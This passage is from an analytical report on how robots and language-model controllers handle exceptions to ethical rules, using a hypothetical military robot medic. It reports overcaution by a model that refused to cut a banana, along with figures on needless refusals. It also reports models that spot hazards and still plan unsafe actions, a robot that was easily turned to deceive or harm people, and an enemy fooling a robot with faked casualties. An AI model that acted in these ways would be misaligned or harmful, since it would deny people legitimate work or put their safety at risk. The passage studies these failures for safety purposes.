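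In some of the later experiments, the robot could also shout "danger!". If the person answered "ok, understood", the robot stopped treating that person as unaware of the danger and no longer intervened. Like the cleaning robot's warning about the glass, this made a harder choice unnecessary.

### When moral theories disagree

Kolker and colleagues have developed a planner for cases in which moral theories conflict and outcomes are uncertain. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and expects his regular delivery in two hours. He has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 16 per cent. He could instead take insulin from his neighbour Carla's house without her permission.

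| If Hal takes the insulin | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Both live | 60% |
| Only Hal dies | 15% |
| Only Carla dies | 15% |
| Both die | 10% |

If each death counts as −10, taking the insulin scores −5 and waiting scores −8.4, so theft is better on a simple sum. But the theft also breaks a duty and exposes Carla to a 25 per cent risk of death that she would not otherwise face.

The planner reviews each possible outcome as if it had already happened. An outcome is open to objection if it involves a wrong that another action could have avoided, and that action had a lower chance of committing the wrong when the decision was made. The planner then looks for the course of action least likely to end in such an outcome. It can apply several moral theories at once, and the people responsible for the system may rank the theories or give them equal rank.

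One advantage of this approach for the medic is that a reasonable decision doesn't become wrong when it has a bad outcome. Suppose the robot stops for a Marine who turns out to have only a sprain, and a patient dies because of the delay. The death would not count against the decision if driving on had been more likely to lead to a death. But if the theories conflict, the result may depend on how people ranked them, just as the cleaning robot's choices depended on its weights.

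### Predicting, explaining and seeing

The four main approaches have different weaknesses.

| Approach | Can people predict the choice? | Can the robot explain it? | What must it perceive or know? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths | Yes, except near the threshold | It can show the sum, but not justify what the sum leaves out | How likely the wound is to be grave, and who is waiting |
| Weighted norms | Only by running the planner, since every weight matters | It can name the norm it suspended and what the alternatives would have cost | The probability of every relevant event |
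| Double effect | Mostly, if the proof finishes in time | It can name the condition that an act failed | Facts that it can treat as certain |
| Simulated consequences | Poorly in a close contest, where tiny differences decided who was saved | It can describe the outcomes it simulated | Where everyone is and where they are going |

Winfield suggests that a robot could use the simulations to explain its behavior. A care robot could re-run its recent actions to answer "why did you just do that?", or simulate a new situation to answer "what would you do if I fell down?" Before sending out a robot medic, commanders could ask it similar questions about different kinds of casualties and cargo, and change its settings if they disliked the answers.

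A robot that can predict what will harm a person can also use that prediction to cause harm. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Winfield reports that it was surprisingly easy to make the helpful robot compete with the person or deceive them. An engineer who reversed one sign in the medic's calculation could make it stay away from casualties or, worse, choose the option that harms them most.

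All these methods also depend on the robot's information about the scene, and the rescue experiments made perception unusually easy. An external tracking system gave the wheeled robot everyone's position, and the experimenters told it where the hole was. The experiments therefore tested how the robot chose, but hardly tested whether it could recognise an emergency with its own sensors.

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) look for the decision with the smallest weighted total of norm violations, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do. But they distinguish the best decision given the agent's beliefs from the best decision given the facts. If the robot medic drives on because it mistakes an unconscious Marine for a dead one, it may have made the best decision given its beliefs, even though that decision was wrong given the facts. Investigators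 would then know to repair its perception rather than its weights.

Their logic also allows a norm to depend on what the robot considers possible. A designer could require the medic to go closer and check any motionless person it considers possibly alive, even if it isn't sure. But the logic records only whether the robot considers something possible, not how likely it is. Someone must still decide what chance is small enough to ignore, because a medic that checked every motionless shape beside the road would rarely reach the hospital in time.

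## Can language models supply the judgement that rules lack?

A human driver would dismiss most of those shapes at a glance as tyres or sandbags, and slow down for the one that looked like a person. Drivers can do this without a list because they know a great deal about the world. Engineers now try to give robots similar knowledge by controlling them with large AI models trained on enormous amounts of text, images and video.

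### From an instruction to a movement

Two models often share the work. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes how Google DeepMind's current robot models divide it:

1. A person tells a humanoid robot to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf.
2. A reasoning model, which takes in language and camera images, works out the steps.
3. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns the words and images into motor commands.
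4. The reasoning model watches the result and decides whether to retry the step, go on to the next one or stop.

In the set-up of *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), the action model plans only half a second ahead. It produces ten actions, the robot carries out five of them, and the model plans again from a new view. The model therefore makes four decisions a second, or 14,400 in an hour's delivery. A different random seed can produce different movements from the same view, some of which may be safe and others unsafe.

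General chat models can't yet replace the specialised action model. Anthropic tested models up to its Mythos Preview on robots and found that none could control a humanoid without a separately trained movement policy. On a good run, though, one model could write its own software to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze.

Neither part of such a robot contains a clause like "unless casualtyCritical". This makes the robot hard to inspect, but may let it recognise an exception that nobody listed. For example, a model trained on many accounts of explosions and concussion could connect a dazed soldier's stagger with the nearby crater, even if M2's definition of "casualty" excluded that soldier.

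A language model can also take account of context. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, give the example of picking up a chainsaw to cut a leg off a table, which is fine for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler clearing away dinner.

### Robot constitutions

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. With language models this is easy. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, put a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a robot constitution, in front of every request to the model. Most of their constitutions come from a largely automatic process:

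1. Take a photograph of an ordinary home or office.
2. Have a model suggest a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and have an image generator add it.
3. Have the model invent good and bad instructions for the new scene, together with rules that would prevent the bad ones. One such rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.
4. Go through the resulting rules one at a time, and keep a rule only if it is new and creates no ethical conflict.

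A model can then amend the rules by generating a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewriting the rule to cover it, and repeating this until it finds no more such cases. For instance, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. The stakeholders who worked with Townsend and colleagues searched for exceptions in much the same way, but by hand.

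To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, which is unrelated to the DARPA programme of the same name. Its questions come from the altered photographs, reports of injuries treated in American hospitals, and invented dilemmas. The model must say whether an instruction violates its constitution or, if it has no constitution, whether the instruction is undesirable. Its score is how often it agrees with human judges. In a second test, the team told the model to reverse its own sense of good and bad but still obey its constitution, to see how much of the guidance came from the written rules.

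| Constitution | Length in characters | Score, normal model | Score, model with reversed values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two-line "good person" constitution, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules drawn from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
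| 128 rules drawn from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The team's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the last row. For a normal model, the constitutions add at most about five percentage points, and the real gain may be smaller, since the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. The short appeal to a good person did slightly better than the 128 detailed rules. Long constitutions help mainly when something has gone wrong with the model itself. Amending a constitution doesn't always help, and Asimov's laws did worse on both tests after they were amended.

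The longest constitution has perhaps 50,000 words. Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions partly because people can read and edit them, but few commanders would read this one closely enough to find a bad exception.

One of the shorter constitutions, with 18 rules as printed, puts the "safety and well-being of others over the completion of my goals". That seems to favor the medic stopping for the Marine, but the hospital's patients are also "others". The robot should also follow instructions carefully, seek guidance in unfamiliar situations, avoid causing distress, and obtain consent before any action. An unconscious Marine can't consent, and traction on a conscious one causes distress. These rules conflict at least as badly as the care robot's did, and the constitution doesn't rank them, so the model still has to judge which matters most. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that constitutions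 need common sense alongside them.

### Models that see a danger and carry on

A model may identify a danger in a written description but miss it through a camera. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. It contains 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos, and 164 images paired with a physical limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg".

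The leading models of September 2025 named the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would affect that injury, and the best model scored 74 per cent. On video, GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks fell by 40 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27. When asked to point to objects they could safely handle, models broke the stated physical limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

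Timing also matters. In the test, a model must identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury shown in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. That is accurate enough for a robot helping a bleeding Marine, but not for one reacting to the man who stepped in front of the convoy.

A model may recognise a hazard and still go ahead with the task. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that in one household benchmark the most cautious of eight robot agents refused only 10 per cent of plainly hazardous tasks. In another benchmark, many agents perceived the hazard but still made an unsafe plan.

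A robot may meet hazards that its instructions don't mention. In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues gave simulated robots 161 ordinary chores with hidden risks. In one, the robot has to put an apple on a plate, but it can see that the plate is dirty only after finding it in a cabinet. Models from 2024 and 2025 completed fewer than 40 per cent of the chores safely. Telling them to list the risks before planning improved safety by 9.3 per cent on average, but completed tasks fell by 9.4 per cent. Lu and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was noticing the risks.

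### Models that refuse to cut a banana

Caution causes its own mistakes. When Sermanet and colleagues had a model check live video against a constitution, it correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because one rule protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg, because another protected living things. (They count only the banana as an error, since people disagree about eggs.)

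There is less evidence on needless refusals than on harmful obedience, and a single accuracy score does not distinguish the two errors. If one instruction in 1,000 is harmful, and a model judges harmful and harmless instructions with the same 88 per cent accuracy, it will refuse about 120 harmless instructions in every 1,000 and, most likely, the harmful one. Everyday instructions are easier to judge than a benchmark's, so the share of harmless instructions refused should be lower in practice. But even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time would refuse about ten harmless instructions for each harmful one.

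*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's July 2026 reasoning model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It halts a humanoid robot when someone comes close and resumes work once the area is clear. It is less good at judging progress, and placed each frame of a video in the correct one of five task stages only 57.4 per cent of the time. The medic would need this skill to know when it had finished with the Marine and could return to its delivery.

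A third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark tests whether a model refuses tasks that break its limits, triggers protective stops, keeps the action model away from tasks it can't do, and asks people for help. None of these behaviours involves leaving one task to take up another.

Google doesn't offer these models for work like the medic's. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation for the reasoning model, tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, also from Google DeepMind, adds that the ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

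Jamming would be a further problem. Developers reach the reasoning model over the internet, so a robot medic that lost its connection could no longer use that model to interpret the scene. Google has an action model that runs on the robot itself, but Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as limited in generalising to tasks unlike those it trained on, and unlisted exceptions are almost by definition such tasks.

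### Triage when experts disagree

Human judges decide the right answers in Google's benchmark, and they mostly agree, but battlefield triage (deciding whom to treat first) often has no agreed answer. Experienced medics may choose differently between the same casualties because one takes more risks or gives more weight to patients already in their care. DARPA started its In the Moment programme in 2022 to work on such decisions. Its researchers measure a trusted person's values and tune a decision-making program to match them, rather than looking for the correct choice.

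*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which came out of this programme, tested the idea on small open models. In one scenario, six casualties reach a field hospital at once, and the medic can treat three and leave the other three to an inexperienced soldier. The researchers described an attribute, such as risk aversion, in the prompt and asked the model what someone with a lot of it, or very little, would choose. They then compared the model's choice with the one labelled for that kind of person. They found that a prompt alone could steer the models. They also tried asking several times and combining the answers.

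*DecisionFlow* (2025) uses similar prompts for military triage. One instructs the model to base its reasoning on continuity of care for current patients. A robot medic given this prompt might put the hospital's patients first, since it is already on an errand for them, whereas one instructed to save whoever is in most danger might stop for the Marine.

A decision can match a person's values and still be wrong or unlawful. One attribute in the 2024 work is moral desert, the idea that some patients deserve treatment more than others. This conflicts with the Geneva Convention's urgency rule, so an army would have to refuse that setting to a commander who wanted it, even if the robot could reproduce it faithfully.

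DARPA planned to test trust by showing triage professionals unlabelled decisions from a tuned program, an untuned one and a human, then asking which they would delegate to. The published evidence that models can be tuned is much stronger than the evidence that professionals would delegate to them. Even if professionals were willing to delegate, that would be weak evidence of the program's good judgment, because people may trust a program that shares their blind spots. To delegate responsibly, an army would have to decide whose values the robot should copy, check that it keeps to them in situations unlike the test scenarios, and name someone who is accountable for the result.

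*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of civilian emergency triage, suggests a clearer way to divide the decision. It separates the probability that a patient needs emergency care from the value judgment about how bad each kind of error is. If missing an emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and *p* is the probability of an emergency, the model should refer the patient when

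*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

With *R* = 9, for example, it should refer anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of an emergency. The researchers asked models separately for the probability and the recommendation, using 1,248 variants of patient cases. They compared the two to work out the value of *R* that a model's decisions implied. They also stated various ratios in plain language to see whether the models' decisions would follow them.

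The medic's earlier threshold of 15 per cent can be read the same way. Driving past a grave wound adds a net 0.34 expected deaths, and stopping for a minor one adds 0.06, so *R* is about 5.7. A commander could write that number down and let ordinary software apply it. The model would then only have to estimate how likely the wound is to be grave.

### Instruction and intent in OpenAI's Model Spec

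The probability and the ratio help only if the robot is allowed to act on them. OpenAI addresses a similar question of authority in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions "don't explicitly address" a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

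This judgment has limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A model may not put its own idea of the general good above this order of authority. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them.

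Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to the medic. It warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model should point out what the person may have overlooked, and should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. It should also support correction and shutdown.

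This is good advice if the medic has a working radio and can tell the commander about the Marine and ask what to do. If the radio is dead, the advice helps much less. Stopping would mean acting on a prediction that the commander would approve. But driving on also relies on a prediction, that the commander would stand by the order, because the commander gave it without knowing about the Marine. Microsoft's draft code, which would have a model fail a task rather than work around its rules, is easier to apply here because it leaves less to interpretation. The medic without a radio is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

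### Acts that a robot cannot take back

OpenAI's example of a hasty decision is an angry email. A chat model can suggest waiting, and nothing happens until someone presses "send". A robot usually moves without such a confirmation step, so it may already have moved an injured person's broken leg by the time anyone sees what it is doing.

Repairing the result afterwards isn't enough either. If a robot puts the apple on the dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the apple is still contaminated. Lu and colleagues therefore check for safety before or after each risky step, because checking only the finished scene would miss the mistake. For the medic, that means checking the Marine's neck before moving the Marine, and the hospital's deadline before unloading the medicine.

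A robot also affects people who never gave it an instruction. Under the new Spec, models must treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. This is a sensible rule for robots, which often learn in simulators. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now lets users override the separate principle that models should control and communicate side effects. This may be reasonable when the side effect is the deletion of the user's own file. On a road or a hospital ward, other people suffer the side effects, and the user has no right to accept that harm for them.

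### Wider coverage or a readable rule

The benchmark gives a reason to doubt that a written constitution can combine broad judgement with a rule that people can inspect. On its injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo scored within a point of each other with no constitution, but 87.6 and 92.0 per cent respectively when given Asimov's Three Laws. The two models made different decisions under the same laws, so a commander who has approved the text still doesn't know how the robot will apply it. The decisions could also change when the manufacturer updates the model, even if the constitution stays the same.

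Engineers can instead keep the model from making the final decision. *RoboSafe* (2025) adds executable safety rules to a household agent, including rules about the order and timing of steps. Current tools can't verify a robot controlled end to end by a large model, so *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) divides the work between two parts. A large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short summary. A separate module then chooses the action, using that summary and simple measurements such as distances to nearby objects. Only the second module needs formal verification.

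This works for safety conditions that depend on the robot's immediate physical surroundings. Engineers could try to prove that the medic will never drive over the Marine, but they couldn't express its duty to stop and help in the same way. Distances alone can't show whether a soldier is wounded or asleep, or how long the hospital can wait.

For the medic, the most defensible use of a language model is probably to supply the facts needed to apply written rules. The model could estimate whether a shape is a casualty and how serious the wound is, while M2 and a number chosen by the commander determine the response. It could also flag anything that seems wrong but matches no rule, in which case the robot would be allowed only to report it and ask. A false alarm would take up a little of the hospital staff's attention, and the robot would gain much of the model's wider coverage without being able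 to invent new tasks.

The drawback is that when nobody answers, the robot will drive on, even if the model has correctly recognised an emergency that no rule describes. If its commanders let it stop in that case, they are approving a decision in advance without being able to read the reasons for it.

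## How can anyone check that a robot judges exceptions correctly?

When nobody can read a robot's reasons, people have to rely on proofs and tests of what it does. Suppose the robot medic drives past a Marine it should have helped. Its program may not follow the rules its commanders approved. The program may follow those rules, but the vision software may have mistaken the Marine for a sandbag. Or the robot may have recognised that the Marine was dying and followed its rules exactly, but the rules were wrong. Engineers need a separate check for each fault, because a robot can pass two of the checks and still fail to help the Marine.

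### Checking a design against its rules

The model checkers that find conflicts inside a set of rules can also compare a robot's design with the rules. Engineers first write a model of everything the design could do. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) explains that the checker then tests a requirement against every possible run of that model. A test drive covers only the events that happen during it. The medic's rule M2 has three yes-or-no exceptions, which make eight combinations, and a checker can easily try them all. With 30 such conditions there would be more than a billion, so engineers usually check a simplified model instead of the full software.

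Calinescu and colleagues give the example of the ALMI care robot, which must call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent. They imagine that its engineers have accidentally given its current task priority over emergencies. The tool reports that this design breaks the rule and prints a sequence of events that shows how, with each passing minute marked "tock".

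| Minute | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Mealtime arrives, the user isn't busy, and the robot tells the user |
| 1 | The robot starts fetching ingredients, then finds the user on the floor |
| 4 | The robot abandons the fetching |
| 6 | The user assents, and the robot calls emergency support |

The robot calls five minutes after finding the user, which is one minute late, and it spent three of those minutes on ingredients. The engineers can see from the printout what to change. The fault appears only when an emergency interrupts another task, as it does for the medic, so a tester who staged a fall while the robot stood idle would probably have seen a prompt call and approved the design.

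Once a design passes, existing tools can translate the model into code, so programmers don't have to rewrite it by hand and risk introducing faults. But the check assumes that the robot detects the fall. Calinescu and colleagues deliberately leave open how a robot gets its information, since a rule about room temperature shouldn't require it to have its own thermometer. If the robot's vision system misidentifies the user as a heap of laundry, the event "HumanOnFloor" never occurs, so the four minutes never start and the robot breaks no rule.

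The check also doesn't show whether the rule itself is good. A design could follow the original version of the rule perfectly and still leave an unconscious user on the floor.

### The best plan, given what the robot believes

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved that their agent always chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The agent is the top layer of an autonomous system's software, which holds beliefs about the world and selects plans. People give it an ethical policy that ranks principles by how serious it would be to violate them, and the agent prefers plans that violate the fewest and least serious principles.

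Suppose the medic's policy ranks letting someone die as worse than delivering routine cargo late. If the robot believes that a dying Marine is lying beside the road, and it has a plan for treating casualties, it will choose to stop. If it mistakes the Marine for a sandbag, it will drive on, and the proof still holds. The robot can also choose only among available plans, so one whose software contains no plan for applying traction might correctly conclude that driving on is the best it can do. In a talk on this work, Fisher said that verifying the agent shows what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

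Such a proof is still useful after an accident. If a verified robot medic passes by a Marine, investigators can rule out a bad choice among its plans. They can check its log for a false belief and, if they find none, examine its plans and policy.

Dennis and Fisher also describe a check on the program that chose actions for a robot like Winfield's, which moved to keep people away from danger. They used Asimov's laws as a test policy and gave the program every possible comparison of two or three tasks under those laws, instead of staging scenes. For three tasks and three laws, there are nine comparisons with three possible results each, or up to 19,683 combinations. They showed that whenever the robot chose a task that broke the law on protecting itself, every other task would have broken a higher-priority law. They add that the check did not show whether Asimov's laws were the ones people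 wanted.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

A proof made in advance covers only the design that engineers modelled. De Sanctis and colleagues add a separate program, SLEEC@run.time, that watches the robot and intervenes during operation. For their rehabilitation robot, it works in three steps:

1. A monitor collects sensor data and turns it into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, it reports a room at 26°C or above as "too warm".
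2. An enforcer runs the rules as an executable model and works out what they now require.
3. An executor turns each requirement into tasks for the robot, which displace whatever it had planned.

The robot has to reach a stable point before it switches. A robot medic halfway across a narrow bridge, for instance, should finish crossing before it turns back for a casualty. Staff can also load revised rules without taking the robot out of service, which is useful when a hospital changes its consent policy.

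De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and the program produced the expected response in every one. The program took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. A truck at 50 km/h travels about a metre in 76 milliseconds, so the delay would rarely matter.

The tests did not check whether the robot could perceive the conditions correctly, because a test program supplied them directly. The researchers chose a small wheeled robot over a real care robot partly to keep the robot's own sensors from interfering. They also built a proof of concept on a real robot. In the 750 tests, the enforcement software ran on a workstation that the robot reached over Wi-Fi. A military robot would have to carry the software on board, because jamming could otherwise cut off its access to the rules.

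The expected responses came from the same reading of the rules that the program used, so a robot could pass a test even if it showed the next exercise to a patient with chest pain, as in the earlier example. De Sanctis and colleagues say that a robot can still behave unacceptably if it has no rules, if the rules leave something out, or if it fails to carry out what the enforcer requires, and enforcement addresses none of these problems.

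### A hundred false stops

A robot can follow its rules perfectly and still stop for the wrong things, especially when real emergencies are rare. Suppose the medic robot makes 10,000 trips and passes someone who needs its help on 10 of them. Its detector catches 95 per cent of real emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other trips. These figures are invented, but that accuracy would be good for a robot on a battlefield.

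| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot stops | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Robot drives on | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| All trips | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only roughly 9 per cent of the robot's stops are justified (9.5 of about 109). The others are false stops that needlessly delay medicine. The robot makes the right decision on 99 per cent of trips, but a robot that never stopped for anyone would be right on 99.9 per cent. Testers therefore need to report false stops and missed exceptions separately, along with how common emergencies are.

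Improving the catch rate would hardly help, because even if the detector found every casualty, only about 9 per cent of stops would be justified. To make half of the stops justified, the engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 1,050 trips. This is difficult because the robot passes many objects on each trip. If it passes 200 shapes that could be a body, even the original false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per trip allows only about one mistake in 20,000 shapes.

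Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on what a stop achieves. In the earlier example with three patients waiting, stopping was worthwhile if the robot was more than 15 per cent sure that the wound was grave. An alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time falls short of that, so the robot should not begin treatment on the alarm alone. It could slow down and look again. If the second look had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first, about 90 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. But the robot may repeat its mistake, because a sandbag that looks like a body from one side often looks like one from the other. If the second look removed only half of the false alarms, the figure would be about 15 per cent, which is at the threshold.

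### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its robot misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials without a miss would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3,000:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The manufacturer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to make the claim with 95 per cent confidence. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,740 trials in total, with no further failures. By the same calculation, the 750 tests of SLEEC@run.time, which found no failures, show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.4 per cent for conditions chosen at random in the same way.

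Each of these trials has to contain an emergency, because a trip along an empty road can't show whether the robot would miss one. At 10 emergencies in 10,000 trips, the medic would have to make three million trips to meet 3,000 of them. That would take too long, so testers have to stage or simulate most emergencies. To support the more modest claim that the robot catches at least 95 per cent of emergencies, testers need only 59 successes in a row. An army could stage that many emergencies with actors in a few weeks.

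The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the robot will meet. Three thousand runs past the same dummy on the same dry road are closer to one trial than to 3,000. If engineers later change the detector, the old trials don't measure the new version's performance, just as the miles that Waymo's cars drove on earlier software don't measure the performance of its current software. A computer can repeat model checking after every change, but model checking can't replace the trials because no one has a complete formal description of what a wounded person looks like.

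### Faked casualties

Test statistics become much less reliable when someone is trying to fool the robot. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent applies to sandbags, tyres and shadows that nobody placed to deceive it. If an enemy put convincing dummies on 100 of the 10,000 trips and the robot stopped for 90 of them, the share of stops that were justified would fall from 9 to about 5 per cent. The average also understates the danger, because the enemy would put its dummies where a stop would do the most harm, such as on the road to a hospital that had just run out of blood, or beside an ambush.

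The commanders could make the detector stricter, but then it would miss more real casualties. The enemy gains either way, because the robot either delivers its medicine late or leaves wounded soldiers behind. A heat sensor would expose a cold dummy but not a living person pretending to be hurt. Commanders could also let the robot stop only once per journey, which would limit the damage, but the robot would then drive past a second casualty, even a real one. If the radio works, the simplest defence is to send the pictures to a person who knows what the enemy has tried that week.

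The law of war forbids soldiers to kill, wound or capture an enemy by pretending to be wounded. A faked casualty that only delays an unmanned robot may fall outside that ban, because nobody is hurt or captured in the deception itself.

An enemy may also use a real casualty as bait. The robot would then be right that the person is badly wounded, but stopping could still be a disaster. A better camera would not fix this, because M2 has an exception for gunfire but none for a likely ambush.

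Random trials are a poor way to find such weaknesses, because an enemy will look for the cases that the testers left out. An army would do better to hire people who know how the robot works and have them try to stop the deliveries. They would produce a list of tricks that work, which engineers can use, but nobody could calculate a failure rate from that list, even by combining it with the 3,000 clean trials.

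### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher describe a case from their own work in which a program correctly followed rules that were wrong. They were building a smart home that had to get people out in a fire, and it used the doctrine of double effect, which forbids causing harm as a means to a good end. They assigned a value of +10 to the residents' safety and −1 to having the lights on, because the lights use electricity.

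At night, people need the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on, which had a small negative value, was therefore a means to the evacuation. The program applied the doctrine correctly, ruled the plan impermissible, and would not evacuate the house. People don't need the lights during the day, so a test at noon would not have revealed the problem.

The developers had chosen the doctrine and the values themselves, and each number looks reasonable. Dennis and Fisher conclude that it isn't enough for stakeholders to approve the rules, because most people would read these ones and see nothing wrong. Even after finding the fault, the developers couldn't agree on a repair. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further result of the lights being on, rather than as a step towards reaching the exit.

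Expert review has similar limits. Four specialists reviewed De Sanctis and colleagues' rules one by one and suggested useful changes. One said that withholding a patient's data without consent was a legal requirement rather than a matter of autonomy, and two others disagreed. All four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, and a reviewer with nursing experience might have asked about chest pain sooner.

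Dennis and Fisher's remedy is to pick situations in which people agree on the answer and check that the system always gives it. They required the smart home to evacuate in any fire, and a model checker can test this while varying everything else, including the time of day. The medic's commanders could require it to stop for a dying casualty whenever the cargo is routine and the road is quiet. M2 meets that requirement. But the commanders can't write a requirement for cases where a Marine and the patients are all in mortal danger until they decide what the robot should do.

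### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (not Google's benchmark of the same name) is the most ambitious effort to test whether machines give the right answer. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, DARPA's January 2024 call for proposals, sets out a plan to fund ways to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a given system is to act well in it. The programme does not build weapons or write software for them. It aims to produce a scale of "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on the levels engineers already use to grade a technology's maturity.

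In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Saab, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

DARPA judges the contractors' benchmarks by three measures. They grade the benchmark itself, much as one would check a ruler before measuring with it.

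| Measure | Meaning | DARPA's example | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can assess | 800 of 1,000 scenarios gives 80% | 80% in the first year, then 95% |
| Repeatability | Whether slightly changed scenarios get the same score | 30 of 50 similar scenarios gives 60% | 68%, then 95% |
| Compactness | How far the inputs can shrink while keeping 90% of the earlier coverage | 100 inputs cut to 40 gives 2.5 | Not set at the start |

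Under these definitions, a high score may not mean that a benchmark is right. Coverage requires a benchmark to measure a scenario "correctly, or without outputting an error", but a benchmark can produce a wrong number without outputting an error. DARPA's formula for repeatability counts how often the benchmark returns the correct level, while its worked example counts how often the scores agree. A benchmark that always made the same mistake would do very well by the example's method. A small change in a scenario can also change the correct score. If the medic's cargo goes from routine to critical, a good benchmark should give a different score to a robot that behaves the same way.

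DARPA's safeguards are a government team that independently evaluates the benchmarks and an advisory group on ethics, law and society. These people would have to notice a benchmark that was consistently wrong, because the three measures would not reveal it.

The programme concentrates on autonomous weapons because DARPA considers them the hardest case and so "the highest possible bar". That reasoning doesn't apply well to the medic, whose main difficulty is starting a rescue rather than holding fire. DARPA's sample list of measures includes no-strike lists, expected damage to civilians and the ability to disengage. It also includes the commander's intent, which would suit the medic, but nothing about noticing a casualty or giving aid. A weapon could therefore earn the top level by never firing near a civilian, even if it never helped a wounded person.

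Some of DARPA's ideas would transfer to the medic. DARPA wants to sort a machine's decisions into ethical true and false positives and negatives, separately from its technical errors. The medic's ethical errors would be false stops and missed exceptions even when it sees the scene correctly. The second year was also to include harder scenarios with deception and perfidy, the legal term for abusing an enemy's trust in protected status. The team from New South Wales works with Arizona State University on the project "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". Its leader, Deane-Peter Baker, says the project aims to judge particular systems rather than discuss autonomous weapons in general, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*.

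### A drone that recognised bystanders and ignored them

The programme was to last two years, with the second optional. As of late 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published coverage or repeatability scores, and the programme's page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, still describes only its aims. But several contractors have published methods, and one team has published results for a simulated drone.

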